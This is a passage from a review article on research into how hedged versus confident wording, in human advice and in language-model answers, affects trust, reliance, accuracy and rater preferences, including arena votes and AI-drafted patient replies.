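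An interval also tells people whether their own forecast is plausible. Gaertig and Simmons explored this by separating participants whose first forecast fell outside the interval from those whose forecast fell inside it. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, they measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Someone who first forecast 140,000 deaths, saw advice of 150,000 and settled on 145,000 would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Showing the interval raised the average weight from 0.49 to 0.56 among people whose first forecasts fell outside it, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among those whose forecasts fell inside. Both differences were significant, so some people may have revised their forecasts because they were outside the interval, while others may have felt less need to revise because they were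 inside it. But the analysis was exploratory, and the decrease among people inside the interval was significant in only one of 11 studies. In two others, people inside the interval followed the advice significantly more often when the interval was shown.

In most of the studies, the adviser's guesses were more accurate than the participants' own, so participants did better by following the advice more. One exception was a human adviser whose baseball forecasts were random and, on average, less accurate than the participants' own. The interval still made people about four points more likely to follow this adviser. Like a confident tone, an interval can make bad advice more credible.

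### The adviser's expertise

Whether people prefer hedging may also depend on the speaker's expertise. *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010) reports three experiments in which non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. The paper proposes that incongruity between a speaker's expertise and confidence attracts the listener's interest.

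*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second of these experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers knew the results. The next table gives the effect of certainty as d, the difference between the average responses to certain and uncertain recommendations, divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts d into the chance that a random person who saw the certain version was more persuaded than one who saw the uncertain version, assuming responses follow a bell curve.

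| Adviser | Effect of certainty, d (95% interval) | Chance that the certain version persuaded more |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 53% |
| Expert | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.52) | 58% |
| Both together | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) | 55% |

Certainty helped a little overall, as the confidence heuristic predicts. Its estimated effect for experts was also positive, with an interval that excludes zero, whereas the incongruity hypothesis predicted a negative effect. The interaction between certainty and expertise explained almost none of the variation in responses (0.00, with an upper limit of 0.02).

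The effect of certainty is significant for experts and not for non-experts, but the two estimates differ by 0.18, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.51 if they are treated as independent. The data are therefore compatible with the same effect in both groups, and they don't establish expertise as a moderator in place of the one that failed.

This kind of uncertainty especially affects claimed reversals. Suppose a study has four equally large groups (expert or non-expert, certain or uncertain). The difference between the effect of certainty for experts and for non-experts has twice the standard error of the average of the two effects. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants. Small studies usually miss such differences, and those that find a significant one tend to exaggerate it. A reversal found in a single small experiment,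 or in one cell of a large table of arena votes, needs a new test with a prediction fixed in advance.

Løhre and colleagues also checked two other explanations. They controlled for the adviser's stated reason for being certain or uncertain, and measured participants' need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Neither changed the effect of certainty in the way they had predicted. In this extended analysis, the advantage of certainty was 0.25 (0.12 to 0.37). But they repeated only one of the three original experiments, so expertise could still matter in other settings.

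The restaurant result is consistent with the findings on percentages. A recommendation is an opinion, and expressing doubt about it is closer to saying "I am not sure" than to giving the odds of a baseball game. Both sets of experiments suggest that this kind of doubt somewhat reduces an adviser's influence.

A more recent proposal is that the listener's way of thinking matters. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Reflective thinking made no difference when the situation itself was highly certain. This fits the sports studies, where a definite forecast of an unpredictable game could look naive. But the finding is about how expert an adviser seems, and people might still be more persuaded by one who sounds surer.

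### What the reader already believes

There is much better evidence that the effect of hedging reverses depending on readers' prior beliefs. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) preregistered the prediction that stating uncertainty would lower trust in evidence that matched readers' beliefs and raise trust in evidence that contradicted them. They tested this in two online experiments in the United States.

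In the first experiment, 601 people rated the safety of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines on four items, each scored from 1 to 6. After a distracting task, they read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute. The statement reported a link between the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, for half of the participants and no link for the other half. Some participants in each group also read that the evidence was uncertain because data were missing. The second experiment used the same design with 1,001 people, who rated whether extreme weather had become more common since 1900 and then read that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent.

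The researchers calculated a consistency score for how well the evidence matched each person's belief. For people who read that there was no link, this was the same as their score for belief in vaccine safety. For people who read that there was a link, the researchers reversed the scale, so a belief score of 5 became a consistency score of 2. Someone who trusted the vaccines therefore scored high after reassuring evidence and low after worrying evidence, and a sceptic scored the other way round. Because both groups included people who read each kind of evidence, the design can separate the effect of evidence matching a person's belief from the effect of the belief itself.

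Participants then rated the information for accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness, and separately rated the trustworthiness of the institute, on scales from 1 to 5. In the regression, the effect of stating uncertainty depends on consistency C, measured in standard deviations from its average:

effect on trust = b + d × C

Here b is the effect of stating uncertainty at average consistency, and d, the interaction, is how much that effect changes with each standard deviation of consistency. This d is unrelated to the d in the previous table. For trust in the information in the first experiment, b was −0.03 and d was −0.34. Stating uncertainty therefore lowered trust by 0.37 standard deviations when C was 1 and raised it by 0.31 when C was −1. The table applies the same calculation to all four outcomes.

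| Outcome | Interaction (95% interval) | Effect when evidence conflicts (C = −1) | Effect at average consistency | Effect when evidence matches (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, trust in information | −0.34 (−0.48 to −0.19) | +0.31 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Vaccines, trust in source | −0.26 (−0.40 to −0.11) | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Weather, trust in information | −0.40 (−0.52 to −0.29) | +0.42 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
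| Weather, trust in source | −0.41 (−0.52 to −0.29) | +0.53 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

In each experiment, the two effects on trust in the information are 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Dries and colleagues also calculated where on the consistency scale the effect became significant. Stating uncertainty raised trust in the vaccine information at scores below 2.47 and lowered it at scores above 4.10. Trust in the source fell significantly only above 5.48, near the top of the scale, so this half of the reversal is weaker.

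Averaging largely cancels out the increases and decreases in trust, and the result also depends on who takes part. Dries and colleagues deliberately recruited people with opposing views. Stating uncertainty would probably have lowered average trust if most participants had already agreed with the evidence, and raised it if most had been sceptical.

The evidence is weaker when the vaccine experiment is split by what participants read. The interaction was significant only among people who read that there was no link. The other group contained fewer people with extreme beliefs, and the researchers had not recruited enough participants to analyse each group separately. They recruited more for the weather experiment, where the reversal appeared with both kinds of evidence, though it was stronger among people who doubted that extreme weather had increased.

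Earlier experiments on immigration, unemployment and climate change found no such interaction. Dries and colleagues suggest that those messages may not have been controversial enough. They themselves tested only uncertainty expressed in words, which tends to affect trust more than numerical uncertainty. In their review of earlier work, error ranges do not seem to affect credibility, but describing disagreement among scientists can reduce it. Hedging because scientists disagree could therefore have a different effect from hedging because data are missing.

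The researchers' explanation is that uncertainty brings a claim closer to a sceptic's view and moves it away from a believer's. Participants' judgments in the weather experiment support this. People who disagreed with the evidence found it more consistent with their beliefs when it included uncertainty, while people who agreed with it found it less consistent. The researchers cannot tell whether the reaction came from feeling or reasoning. A sceptic could reasonably find a weaker claim easier to accept, so these results do not show an error of judgment.

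Stating uncertainty reduced the influence of prior belief on trust. When uncertainty was not stated, a one standard deviation increase in consistency with readers' prior beliefs was associated with 0.58 standard deviations more trust in the vaccine information and 0.50 more in the weather information. When it was stated, the figures were about 0.24 and 0.10. The hedged statements may therefore have given a less biased test of the evidence.

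### Rating, choosing, following and believing

Researchers use "preference" for several outcomes, and a hedge can affect each one differently. None of these experiments measured simple liking, although the sports studies came close by measuring ratings of competence and credibility. People in those studies gave lower ratings to advisers who said "I am not sure", but they were no less likely to follow advice that was itself uncertain.

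The last two studies in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* asked people to choose between an adviser who made definite predictions and one who gave approximate chances. The adviser who gave chances was chosen by 83.8% of people when listed first and 82.4% when listed second. This effect was much larger than the three-point increase in following advice that included a confidence interval, although the wordings also differed. Seeing both advisers together may make a realistic forecast stand out, just as Weaver and Garcia's law professors judged longer CVs differently when they saw them side by side. Arena votes resemble this choice more than they resemble ratings of a single adviser.

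Trust and belief can move in opposite directions. Among people who considered vaccines safe, stating uncertainty about the reassuring evidence lowered trust in the information but made them more likely to believe that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy. They seem to have taken the warning into account despite trusting the message less. Dries and colleagues urge caution, because some participants may have treated the question about their beliefs as a test of whether they had read the statement.

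## Experiments on hedged and confident language-model answers

As with human advisers, a hedge in a language model's answer can lower one of trust, reliance and accuracy while raising another. *Trust* is an attitude towards the system, while *reliance* is a decision to act on its output, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from research on how people work with machines. *Accuracy* is whether the person reaches the right conclusion. Hedges tend to lower approval of a model when people have little except its wording to judge it by, but some of the same hedges help people avoid the model's mistakes.

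### Rating an answer and checking it

Two early studies seem to disagree about whether people rate hedged answers lower. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they told the models to respond either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or assertively, as if they knew it well. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked for specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the output was.

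Cautious outputs received the lowest quality ratings, and the correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Tone may not have caused the higher ratings, because people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. Hosking and his co-authors checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves, and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had. The gap was larger than usual for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and his co-authors found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. This disagreement is stronger evidence that crowdworkers misjudged cautious outputs than the low quality ratings are.

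The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates. Low ratings may also have been fair for some of the tasks, such as writing a product description, where sounding unsure about the product makes the response worse.

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, given a reference answer for each question. The researchers prepared 100 answers in plain, confident and hedged versions, and gave each version to three of the nine people. They correctly judged 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of the confident ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones. But language-model judges mostly marked hedged answers down.

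About 84% of the answers in the full benchmark were correct, so a general reluctance to accept hedged answers would have lowered the judges' accuracy. If hedges had made judges reject an extra 10 in every 100 answers, right or wrong, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points. The 300 judgments per version would probably have been enough to detect a fall of that size, but not one of two or three points. The judges agreed with one another somewhat less often about hedged answers.

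The two studies differed greatly in how much people had to check for themselves. Comparing an answer with a reference takes little effort, and tone then adds almost no information, so c is close to 1 in the signalling formula. The crowdworkers had no reference when they looked for factual errors, and those who rated quality could treat tone as part of it. Arena votes, in which tentative answers tended to lose, resemble these quality ratings more than they resemble the reference task. But the texts and hedges also differed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't establish that the reference answer removed the bias.

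### Reliance on wording alone, in four languages

People may have only an answer's wording to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Hedges therefore differ greatly in strength, which is a reason not to simply count them.

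In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested reliance in English, French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English and gave each person 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the question and the beginning of a model's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. The answer's content could not influence them because they never saw it, which corresponds to a c of zero in the signalling formula.

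The researchers then multiplied the rate of reliance on confident wording by the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Language | Reliance on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
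| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a projection that combines error rates from multiple-choice exam questions with reliance rates from trivia, so it assumes that people would rely on answers to both equally often. The English figure averages over all three bilingual groups, which makes comparisons between rows less reliable than comparisons within the same people.

The same Japanese speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was hedged, moderate or confident. Rathi and colleagues conclude that these speakers discount hedges in Japanese, where hedging is more common. That is plausible, but reliance on confident wording rose too. If both rose by the same amount, a hedge would reduce reliance just as much in Japanese as in English. To show that hedges have less effect in Japanese, the researchers would have to compare the gap between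 hedged and confident wording in the two languages. They did not report that hedges raised reliance in any language, so there is no sign that the effect reverses.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and measured trust, reliance and accuracy. Everyone could use the internet, and 290 of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no hedges.

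| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but helped them answer correctly more often. People's general belief in the system, the other measure of trust, hardly changed. The system was wrong half the time, and people who never saw its answers were right 74.2% of the time, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from seeing those answers.

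The impersonal hedges produced no significant difference between groups. But within the group that saw them, people's final answers matched 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant fall. The fall in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was smaller and not significant. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only people's intention to use the system differed significantly. The evidence that first-person hedges change people's answers more than impersonal ones do is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that they make the system less appealing.

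Participants' explanations suggest why. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to attribute them to the system's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), and less likely to attribute them to conflicting information or a hard question (41.3% against 51.5%). Similarly, human advisers were rated lower when they said "I am not sure", but not when they gave a 57% chance.

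Seeing a few hedges may also make people warier of every answer. In the first-person group, people were right 75.7% of the time when the answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not. Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges, so most of the improvement did not depend on which answers were hedged. Alternatively, the first-person group may have happened to contain more careful people.

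Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, the hedges fell on right and wrong answers alike. In an exploratory analysis, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right. If the system is right in a share p of cases, these figures imply:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × 15.2 − p × 11.7

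When half of a system's answers are correct (p = 0.5), adding hedges at random raises people's accuracy by about 2 points. The effect reaches zero when p is about 0.57, and at 0.9 it is a loss of about 9 points. First-person hedges raise accuracy by 8.4 points when the answer is wrong and lower it by 3.0 points when the answer is correct, so their net effect turns negative when p passes about 0.74. The exact thresholds mean little, because people might treat a more reliable system differently. But the effect of random hedges on accuracy should reverse at some point as a system improves, even if people react to each hedge in the same way.

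### Confident reasoning and unnoticed errors

Tone can also change how closely people read without changing what they approve of. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each: an image, a short moral scenario, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the other examples, the researchers had left out a step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" to hedge, or "definitely" and "obvious" to sound confident.

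| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone significantly affected how often people reported errors but not their agreement or trust, so a survey of approval alone would have found no effect. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. People reported errors only slightly more often with hedged explanations than with neutral ones, and the intervals overlap widely. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that confident wording reduces error reports than that hedging increases them.

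The percentages in the first column appear to include the sound explanations, because people reported errors in an average of 58% of the flawed ones, which is higher than any figure in the table. They reported errors in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. Part of the drop under a confident tone may therefore be due to fewer false alarms. False alarms are unlikely to account for all of it, because people reported errors in only 15.5% of the sound explanations, and Park and colleagues found the largest effect of tone where a step was missing.

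### Hedging the wrong answers

If people discount hedged answers whether or not the answers are right, a hedge helps when the answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. In each recording, a person told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces or the model's board. The researchers asked 210 new participants to take that person's role, read the conversation up to one of the model's messages, and choose whether to accept the placement. About 36% of the placements were right.

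The original messages were vague and often repeated the instruction. In three versions, the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and in two of these they also added hedges. In one, they used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the other, they asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread.

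| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and the model's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The fall from 78% to 36% in acceptance of wrong placements combines the effects of the description and the hedges. The effect of a hedge is clearer on the wrong placements that carried one, of which participants accepted 59% with the description alone and 34% with a hedge. Acceptance of right placements did not change significantly (79% to 74%). But no right placement carried a hedge in the hedged version, so this result shows only that hedges on other messages did little to reduce acceptance of unhedged right ones.

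The model's own hedges were a harder test of this because they also marked correct placements. Of the 42 placements they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all placements that were wrong, so the hedges gave almost no information about where the errors were. Acceptance of the wrong placements they marked fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant. Acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%, though this comparison rests on 13 placements and the researchers did not test it separately. Newer models may not solve the problem, because this kind of uncertainty was also a weak guide to errors in GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

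Participants thought the model sounded about equally unsure in both hedged versions, with average ratings of 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, but discrimination between right and wrong answers was good in one version and poor in the other. A rater who penalises every hedge equally would give the useful version no credit for its better discrimination. However, Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do after reading a recording. People in a live game could also ask the model to explain itself.

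These results fit those of Kim and colleagues better than the puzzle paper suggests. The paper reports that hedges in the earlier experiment reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but the first-person hedges did improve accuracy. The studies are less consistent about whether a hedge makes people wary of other answers. When the researchers hedged only wrong placements, people also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong placements, 37% compared with 51%. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong placements rose from 56% to 62%. People may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

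Some ways of showing uncertainty can even increase agreement with a model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a model more when the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens. They were also more confident in their own final answers than people who saw uncertainty marked at the level of relations. This resembles the earlier finding that a confidence interval makes people slightly more likely to follow an adviser. Marking the doubtful parts of an answer may make the rest seem reliable, though the experiment does not establish this.

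### Does the effect depend on the stakes?

The experiments with medical questions and with trivia differ in too many ways to isolate an effect of stakes. Kim and colleagues' participants were also answering assigned questions, and the researchers note that people might behave differently when they have symptoms of their own. The signalling account predicts that tone matters less when the stakes are high, but a hedge also warns of possible error, and people have more reason to heed that warning when an error could hurt them.

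People's accounts of their own habits suggest greater caution. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant said they would "never trust ChatGPT" on important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. The participant was describing trust in the system in general, not a reaction to hedges.

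*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health information. Warnings about the risks of language models lowered people's trust on every scale the researchers used, but did not significantly change how confident people were in their decisions about whether to rely on the models. Unlike a hedge on a particular answer, a general warning doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. A more direct test of hedging would give people the same question and the same hedge, vary only the consequences of a mistake, and record which answer they prefer and which one they act on.

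## Comparisons of rater groups and of stakes

When two studies disagree about a preference, the cause may be the raters, the texts or the task. Giving the same texts to different groups rules out the texts as the cause, but few researchers have done this. In one such comparison, experts preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did. None of the comparisons reliably shows one group liking a surface feature that another dislikes, and the evidence on the effect of stakes is even weaker.

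### Experts and crowdworkers

In *Style Over Substance* (2023; conference proceedings 2025), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were correct, or contained one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each kind had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200. The experts all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English. The questions needed no specialist knowledge.

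The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess that uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a different unit:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The experts' helpfulness ratings were 1208 for long correct answers and 979 for short ones, while the crowdworkers' were 1045 and 983. The next table converts these and other ratings into the chance that the longer answer wins, counting a tie as half a win.

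| Longer answer | Shorter answer | Question | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Which is more helpful? | 59% | 79% |
| Correct | Correct | Which is better overall? | 67% | 68% |
| Several major errors | Correct | Which is more helpful? | 58% | 55% |
| Several major errors | Correct | Which is better overall? | 58% | 31% |

Experts also preferred longer answers. When the answers contained one minor error, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes, experts rated long answers 212 to 255 points above short ones on helpfulness, compared with 55 to 63 points for crowdworkers.

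This doesn't show that the experts were more biased, because Wu and Aji's definition of helpfulness included the depth of the answer, and the experts may have followed the instructions more closely. The crowdworkers' ratings also varied less on every criterion, as they would if many votes were careless. If two thirds of the crowdworkers' votes were coin flips and the rest matched the experts', the experts' 79% would become about 60% among the crowdworkers.

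In the last row, the crowdworkers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, while the experts preferred the short one. Both groups preferred the longer answer when both answers were correct, so this difference is not a reversal of the length preference. The experts gave more weight to errors, as the signalling account predicts for raters who check more. But when asked only about helpfulness, even the experts leaned slightly towards the long answer with major errors.

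Wu and Aji describe the experts as the group least biased towards length in the overall verdicts, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The experts also declared more ties and penalised errors more, and both can lower that count. When the two answers had the same kind of error or none, the gap between long and short answers was larger among experts for five of the six kinds of answer. All these figures are rough, because 200 comparisons amount to about three for each possible pairing, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A preference for 100 words over 50 is also weak evidence about a choice between 400 and 800.

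By contrast, crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries were barely correlated with length. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed scores for 1,600 summaries by 16 systems. Five crowdworkers and three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The correlations between the crowdworkers' scores and summary length were 0.032 for coherence, 0.054 for consistency, −0.006 for fluency and 0.087 for relevance. Length therefore explains less than 1% of the variation in scores for each quality, and the negative correlation for fluency is too close to zero to count as a reversal.

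The task-norms account could explain this, since summaries are supposed to be short. But the crowdworkers' scores were also almost unrelated to the experts' scores and to which system had written the summary. The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, so their scores were not random, but Narayanan could not explain why the groups differed. It is therefore risky to conclude that people in general don't care how long a summary is.

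Narayanan does not report a matching correlation between the experts' scores and length, but differences between systems explained 26.5% of the variation in those scores before an adjustment for length and 26.1% after it. The systems' summaries differed considerably in length, so length explains little of why the experts rated some systems higher than others. The experts also scored the summaries twice, the second time after seeing one another's scores, while the crowdworkers scored them once and alone. This may partly explain the difference between the groups.

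### Education, profession and user population

A large arena with identifiable voters could settle some of these questions. Scale AI, which Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes as a data-labelling startup, runs an arena called SEAL Showdown. Its voters come from the company's network of contributors, who get free access to leading models and may vote when the site offers them a comparison. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also tended to prefer more heavily formatted responses.

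The published results do not show whether these preferences depend on education or on the difficulty of the prompt. Scale AI reports the share of users at each level of education, with only 5.1% having a high-school education or less, but does not report style coefficients for each level. Its analysis by difficulty compares only versions of Claude with and without extended thinking. The versions with extended thinking did better on hard prompts, but the comparison does not measure preferences for length or formatting. Outside researchers cannot estimate these effects themselves because the company does not share the votes behind its rankings.

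Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) presents rankings by user group as an advantage over rival arenas, on a page that also advertises the company's data services.

Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, later analysed 108,176 Showdown comparisons by the voter's profession. Adding profession to a statistical model with style controls significantly improved its fit, even after they accounted for prompt topic. In coding comparisons, for example, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. But they report no style coefficients by profession. If engineers liked terse answers more than other people did, that taste could appear in this analysis as a preference for models that write tersely.

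Profession is also confounded with the task. Experts asked harder questions, and more than half of the prompts that legal and medical professionals wrote about their own fields were highly difficult. Comparing lawyers' votes with other people's therefore means comparing votes on different requests, even within the same topic.

*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* estimates style preferences separately for different populations. The paper uses two collections of Chatbot Arena votes and the MultiPref dataset, each with 1,069 to 1,472 comparisons after filtering, plus 162 choices from an experiment with ten people in the UK. The paper's text and its results table swap the names of the two Chatbot Arena collections, so they appear as A and B in the table below. The table gives the reported change in a response's odds of winning as a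 feature becomes stronger, with an asterisk where the estimate is significant.

| Feature | Arena A | Arena B | MultiPref | UK experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | +68.0%* | +88.0%* | +19.9% | +3.1% |
| Formatting | +16.0%* | +8.5% | +23.0%* | +14.0% |
| Complex vocabulary | +11.7% | +26.9%* | +45.0%* | +27.8% |
| Friendliness | −8.0% | +28.9%* | +10.0% | +40.2%* |
| Authoritative tone | −0.4% | +3.4% | −11.0%* | +17.8% |
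| Persuasive tone | −12.1% | −6.2% | +17.9%* | −7.0% |

Richness is a count of nouns, adjectives and conjunctions, so it usually rises with length. The estimates for richness, formatting and complex vocabulary are positive in all four populations. The other three features each have positive estimates in some populations and negative estimates in others, but none is significantly positive in one population and significantly negative in another. The same is true of the three features left out of the table.

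The researchers conclude that populations differ from the fact that different features are statistically significant in each. As with the experiment on restaurant recommendations, that pattern alone does not establish a difference. The estimates for an authoritative tone come closest to showing a disagreement about confident wording, but the positive estimate comes from only ten people. The evidence is clearer that groups differ in how much they rely on confidently worded and hedged answers, since bilingual speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English.

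Raters within a group may differ from each other more than the averages of two groups differ. Fradkin and colleagues used their model of Arena votes to simulate choosing the best of ten models' answers for each user. Choices based only on the prompt beat a single fixed model's answers 54% of the time, and choices that also used the individual's tastes beat them 65% of the time. These gains partly reflect differences in how much users value accuracy, so they are not due to style alone.

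Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence of personal taste in participants' requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A smaller weight may still be positive, so this is not evidence of a reversal. Participants' stated priorities among broad qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict the weight they gave length, so an analyst who grouped people by those priorities could miss the difference.

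Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points in that study. The simulation may have found a larger gain because it assumed that each user's tastes were already known. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate those tastes well.

### Patients who read and clinicians who write

A longer reply to a patient's message may give the patient more information or reassurance, but it takes the clinician more time to write.

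Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, asked 30 members of the public to rate, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with clinicians' original replies and a language model's replies to 59 patient messages from US health records. In the table, β is the change in satisfaction, in standard deviations, associated with a reply one standard deviation longer.

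| Author of reply | Ratings | Average length in characters | Average satisfaction | β for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 195 | 254 | 3.05 | 0.23 (P = 0.002) |
| Language model | 213 | 1,471 | 3.96 | 0.10 (P = 0.16) |

An extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.12 standard deviations more satisfaction for the clinicians' replies, but only about 0.03 for the model's. That would fit diminishing returns, since the clinicians' replies were much shorter. But the two values of β differ by 0.13, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.33 when calculated from the P values, so the evidence that the preference levels off is weak. Both values are positive, so the study provides no evidence of a reversal.

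Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may make people less satisfied with clinicians' replies, but their results by specialty do not clearly support this. Clinicians in internal medicine wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, yet length had almost no association with satisfaction in that specialty (β = 0.006). The weak association could be due to chance, since there were only 78 ratings. Six clinicians also assessed replies in the study, but they rated information quality and empathy rather than satisfaction, so the results cannot show whether they liked longer replies more or less than the public did.

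In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients having imaging exams rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher than hospital websites on a seven-point scale and praised the more detailed explanations. The patients' age and sex had no significant effect. The texts differed in clarity as well as detail, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

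Clinicians' behaviour suggests that they want shorter replies than the models write. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and that clinicians in real-world trials nearly always edited the drafts before sending them. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. In another, the physician kept the first paragraph of the draft but added details about the patient.

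*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that when physicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86% of its words in the message they sent. They may have kept the words because the text suited them, or only because deleting acceptable text takes effort.

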